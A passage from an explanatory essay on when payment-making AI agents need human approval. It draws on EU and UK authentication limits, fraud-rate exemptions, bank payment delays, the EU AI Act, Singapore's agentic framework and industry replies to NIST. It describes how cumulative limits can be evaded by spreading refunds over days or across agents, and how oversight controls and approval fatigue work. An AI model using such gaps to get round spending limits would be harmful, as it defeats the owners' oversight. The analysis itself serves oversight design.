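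A cumulative limit can still fail if it resets every day or covers only one agent. An agent that stays below 300 dollars a day could finish the 50 refunds in 17 days, and ten agents with separate limits could issue 2,700 dollars in refunds on the first day. The limit should therefore cover all agents that follow the same instructions, and somebody should review the earlier refunds before the count starts again.

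European payment law combines the two kinds of limit. Banks must normally apply strong customer authentication, which requires at least two types of proof: something the payer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets banks skip this check for small payments.

| Payment | Limit per payment | Limit since the last authentication |
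|---|---|---|
| Remote, such as online | 30 euros | 100 euros in total, or five payments in a row |
| Contactless, in a shop | 50 euros | 150 euros in total, or five payments in a row |

These rules depend on the amount of a payment, not on how likely it is to be wrong. It matters whether a limit applies to the total amount or the number of payments, because five online payments of 30 euros come to 150 euros, which is over the 100-euro limit on the total. The British version for remote payments, in the Financial Conduct Authority's *Article 16 Low-value transactions* (2021), sets limits of 25 pounds per payment and either 85 pounds in total or five payments in a row.

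Authentication mainly establishes who is paying, but the EU regulation also makes it work somewhat like an approval prompt. For remote payments, the payer must see the amount and the recipient, and changing either one invalidates the payer's authentication code. For a batch of payments, the code applies to the total, a figure that Citibank's three reviewers did not have.

### Standing permission to pay

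The same regulation lets a person approve some payments in advance. A payer can authenticate once to put a recipient on a trusted list, or to start a series of identical payments to one recipient, and the bank may then skip authentication for later payments. The bank may also skip it for transfers between a person's own accounts at that bank. These exemptions depend on the recipient or the pattern of payments, but transfers between a person's own accounts are also usually reversible, since the owner can send the money back.

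An agent with permission to spend needs a narrow mandate, which might specify the supplier, the purpose, a limit per payment, a monthly total and an end date. Approving a trusted recipient doesn't prevent a payment of the wrong amount, and approving a fixed series of payments doesn't suit an agent that buys different things each week. Bengio and colleagues expect agents that deal with several organisations to rely on shared standards, including the Agent Payments Protocol, and warn that how these standards govern agents is becoming as important as the technology.

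The consumer limits may not apply to companies. Regulators can exempt dedicated corporate payment systems that they consider at least as secure, so a company whose agent pays invoices through an exempt system has to set its own limits.

### Limits that follow the fraud rate

The EU regulation also lets a bank or payment company skip authentication for larger remote payments if its fraud rate is low enough. The provider calculates this rate every quarter by dividing the value of fraudulent payments, recovered or not, by the value of all payments of that type.

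| Highest payment without authentication | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, bank transfers | Fraud rate × amount, cards | Fraud rate × amount, transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 euros | 0.13% | 0.015% | 13 cents | 1.5 cents |
| 250 euros | 0.06% | 0.01% | 15 cents | 2.5 cents |
| 500 euros | 0.01% | 0.005% | 5 cents | 2.5 cents |

The last two columns give a rough average loss for a payment at the limit, assuming that such payments have the same fraud rate as the rest. For cards, the loss is about the same at 100 and 250 euros, as it would be if the limits were based on expected loss. The 500-euro limit is stricter, because it is five times the 100-euro limit but allows only a thirteenth of the fraud rate. Bank transfers must meet a tougher standard at every limit, which makes sense if they are harder to reverse than card payments, though the regulation gives no reason.

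Besides keeping its fraud rate within the limit, the company must check each payment for warning signs such as unusual spending, malware or an abnormal location. It must report to the authorities as soon as its fraud rate exceeds the limit, and it loses the exemption if the rate stays above the limit for two consecutive quarters. It can use the exemption again after one quarter at or below the limit. Auditors check the method and the reported rates at least once a year.

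Britain has gone further with contactless cards. The old rules allowed up to 100 pounds per payment and either 300 pounds in total or five payments in a row, according to Linklaters' *FCA suggests relaxing contactless payment limits*. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA updates guidance in Payment Services and Electronic Money Approach Document* reports that the FCA replaced these limits with a risk-based exemption on 19 March 2026. Banks with strong fraud controls can now set their own limits, which the FCA hopes will give them a reason to improve those controls.

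Most banks were expected to keep their existing limits, and Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped* reports that they made no immediate changes. This doesn't prove that 100 pounds was the right amount, since customers already know that limit and a bank that raises it is responsible for the losses.

### Time to investigate

Banks can also delay payments they suspect are fraudulent. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* normally require a UK bank to get the money to the recipient's bank by the end of the first business day after it receives the order. If the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, it may hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day. It must establish those grounds by the end of the first business day, and by then it must also tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and any information it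 needs from them.

Unlike the authentication limits, this rule has no minimum amount. It depends on evidence about the particular payment, and it permits a delay only to make enquiries, and only for as long as those enquiries take. This is close to the economic case for waiting.

Under the FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), suspicion needs an objective factual basis, so an unusual payment is only a reason to look more closely. The bank must cover any interest and charges that the delay directly causes, such as a credit card late fee, but not wider losses, such as a missed investment. A bank that counts only its own costs will therefore underestimate the cost of delay to its customers.

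Some firms asked what to do if they were still suspicious after four days but had found nothing more. The FCA answered that a delay doesn't change the terms on which a bank can refuse a payment. So a bank can't refuse just because time has run out, and without other grounds it presumably has to make the payment. A timeout should usually stop an agent from deleting something, but a bank's customer has ordered the payment and is entitled to have it made.

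The delay would help little against an agent's honest mistakes. If an agent misreads an invoice and pays the wrong supplier, nobody has been dishonest, so the bank has no right to hold the payment on these grounds. The delay would be better suited to cases where a forged invoice deceives the agent.

The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would similarly require payment companies to be able to delay suspicious payments and let customers set their own limits, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 And PSR*. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December 2026 as the provisional date for Parliament's vote, and most of the rules would not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

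### What governments ask of agents

None of these payment rules is specifically about AI. The EU's AI Act is, but its human oversight rule, Article 14, covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The people overseeing such a system must be able to intervene, stop it, and disregard, override or reverse its output. A programming agent like the one at PocketOS would probably not be covered.

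An amendment to the EU AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed companies' duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems. It sets no amount or error rate above which a person must approve an action, and a stop button is little use against a payment that arrives in seconds. If a high-risk system can take irreversible actions, its developer may need to require human approval before them to make oversight effective, but the article doesn't prescribe a design.

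Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* is more specific. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, organisations should require human approval at significant checkpoints, and there are four reasons to have one:

- the decision has high stakes
- the action is irreversible
- the agent is behaving unusually
- the action crosses a boundary that the user has set.

This covers several cases that a simpler rule would miss, such as a reversible change that could take a hospital's systems offline, which would need approval because of the stakes. But the second condition, taken literally, has the same drawback with tiny final payments as Roitman's rule, so a company has to decide how large an irreversible loss must be to require approval.

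The Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. According to its companion report, people can't approve every step when agents take long series of actions. The report calls for structured human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Besides approval before an action, methods include monitoring the agent as it works, reviewing actions in batches, and using AI to help the reviewer.

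The report also recommends that operators be able to pause, stop and reverse an agent's work, using controls the agent can't tamper with. China's *AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0* similarly calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for highly autonomous systems.

In the United States, the standards institute NIST has asked companies how to secure agents. Microsoft replied that only actions with a higher impact or greater uncertainty should go to a person. Of these proposals, this comes closest to using confidence as a condition. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a central weakness. All three companies sell AI products that would run with fewer interruptions under a policy like Microsoft's, but the experiments on reviewers support the concern about fatigue.

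### Fixed limits or limits that follow expected loss?

Like a hard prohibition, a fixed limit needs no estimates and is easy to check. If an agent may not refund more than 100 dollars without approval, an auditor can search the records for larger refunds and see whether a person approved them.

The drawback is that the same limit applies to reliable and unreliable agents. With the illustrative figures, an agent that gets 0.1% of payments wrong should ask for approval only above 8,750 dollars. Making it ask about a 1,000-dollar payment wastes about 6 dollars each time. An agent that gets 1% wrong should ask about that payment, though doing so saves only about a dollar. The case for a limit based on expected loss is stronger when the stakes are higher or the error rates differ more.

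But the company must be able to measure those rates. Large banks process enough payments to calculate a fraud rate every quarter, but a company's agent may make too few. Suppose an agent makes 1,500 payments a quarter and gets 0.13% of them wrong. There is a 14% chance that it will make no mistakes in a quarter and so look as reliable as an agent with an error rate of 0.01%. If the company then raises the limit, it does so because the agent was lucky. The graduated autonomy that the Singapore Consensus favours, in which a company relaxes approval as an agent proves reliable, has the same problem.

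The European fraud table is a workable compromise. The limits are fixed, so anyone can check whether a payment exceeded one, but a company's measured record determines which limit applies. A company could do the same for its agents, with perhaps three limits and a minimum number of audited payments before an agent moves to a higher one. It should also move agents back down when their record worsens, but faster than the EU does. A payment company there can exceed the permitted fraud rate for almost two quarters before it loses the exemption, which is far too slow for an agent that can issue 50 wrong refunds in a minute. The company would still need a cumulative limit to stop the refunds before they show up in the measured error rate.
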